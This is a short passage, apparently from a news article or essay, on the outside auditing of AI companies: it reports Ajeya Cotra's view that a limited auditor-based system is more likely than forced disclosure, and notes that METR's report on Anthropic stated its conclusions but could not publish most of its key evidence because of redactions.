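Cotra doubts that it will happen, because governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and METR is developing prototypes for one. METR's November report on Anthropic shows the limits of such a system. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but it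 could not publish most of its key evidence.
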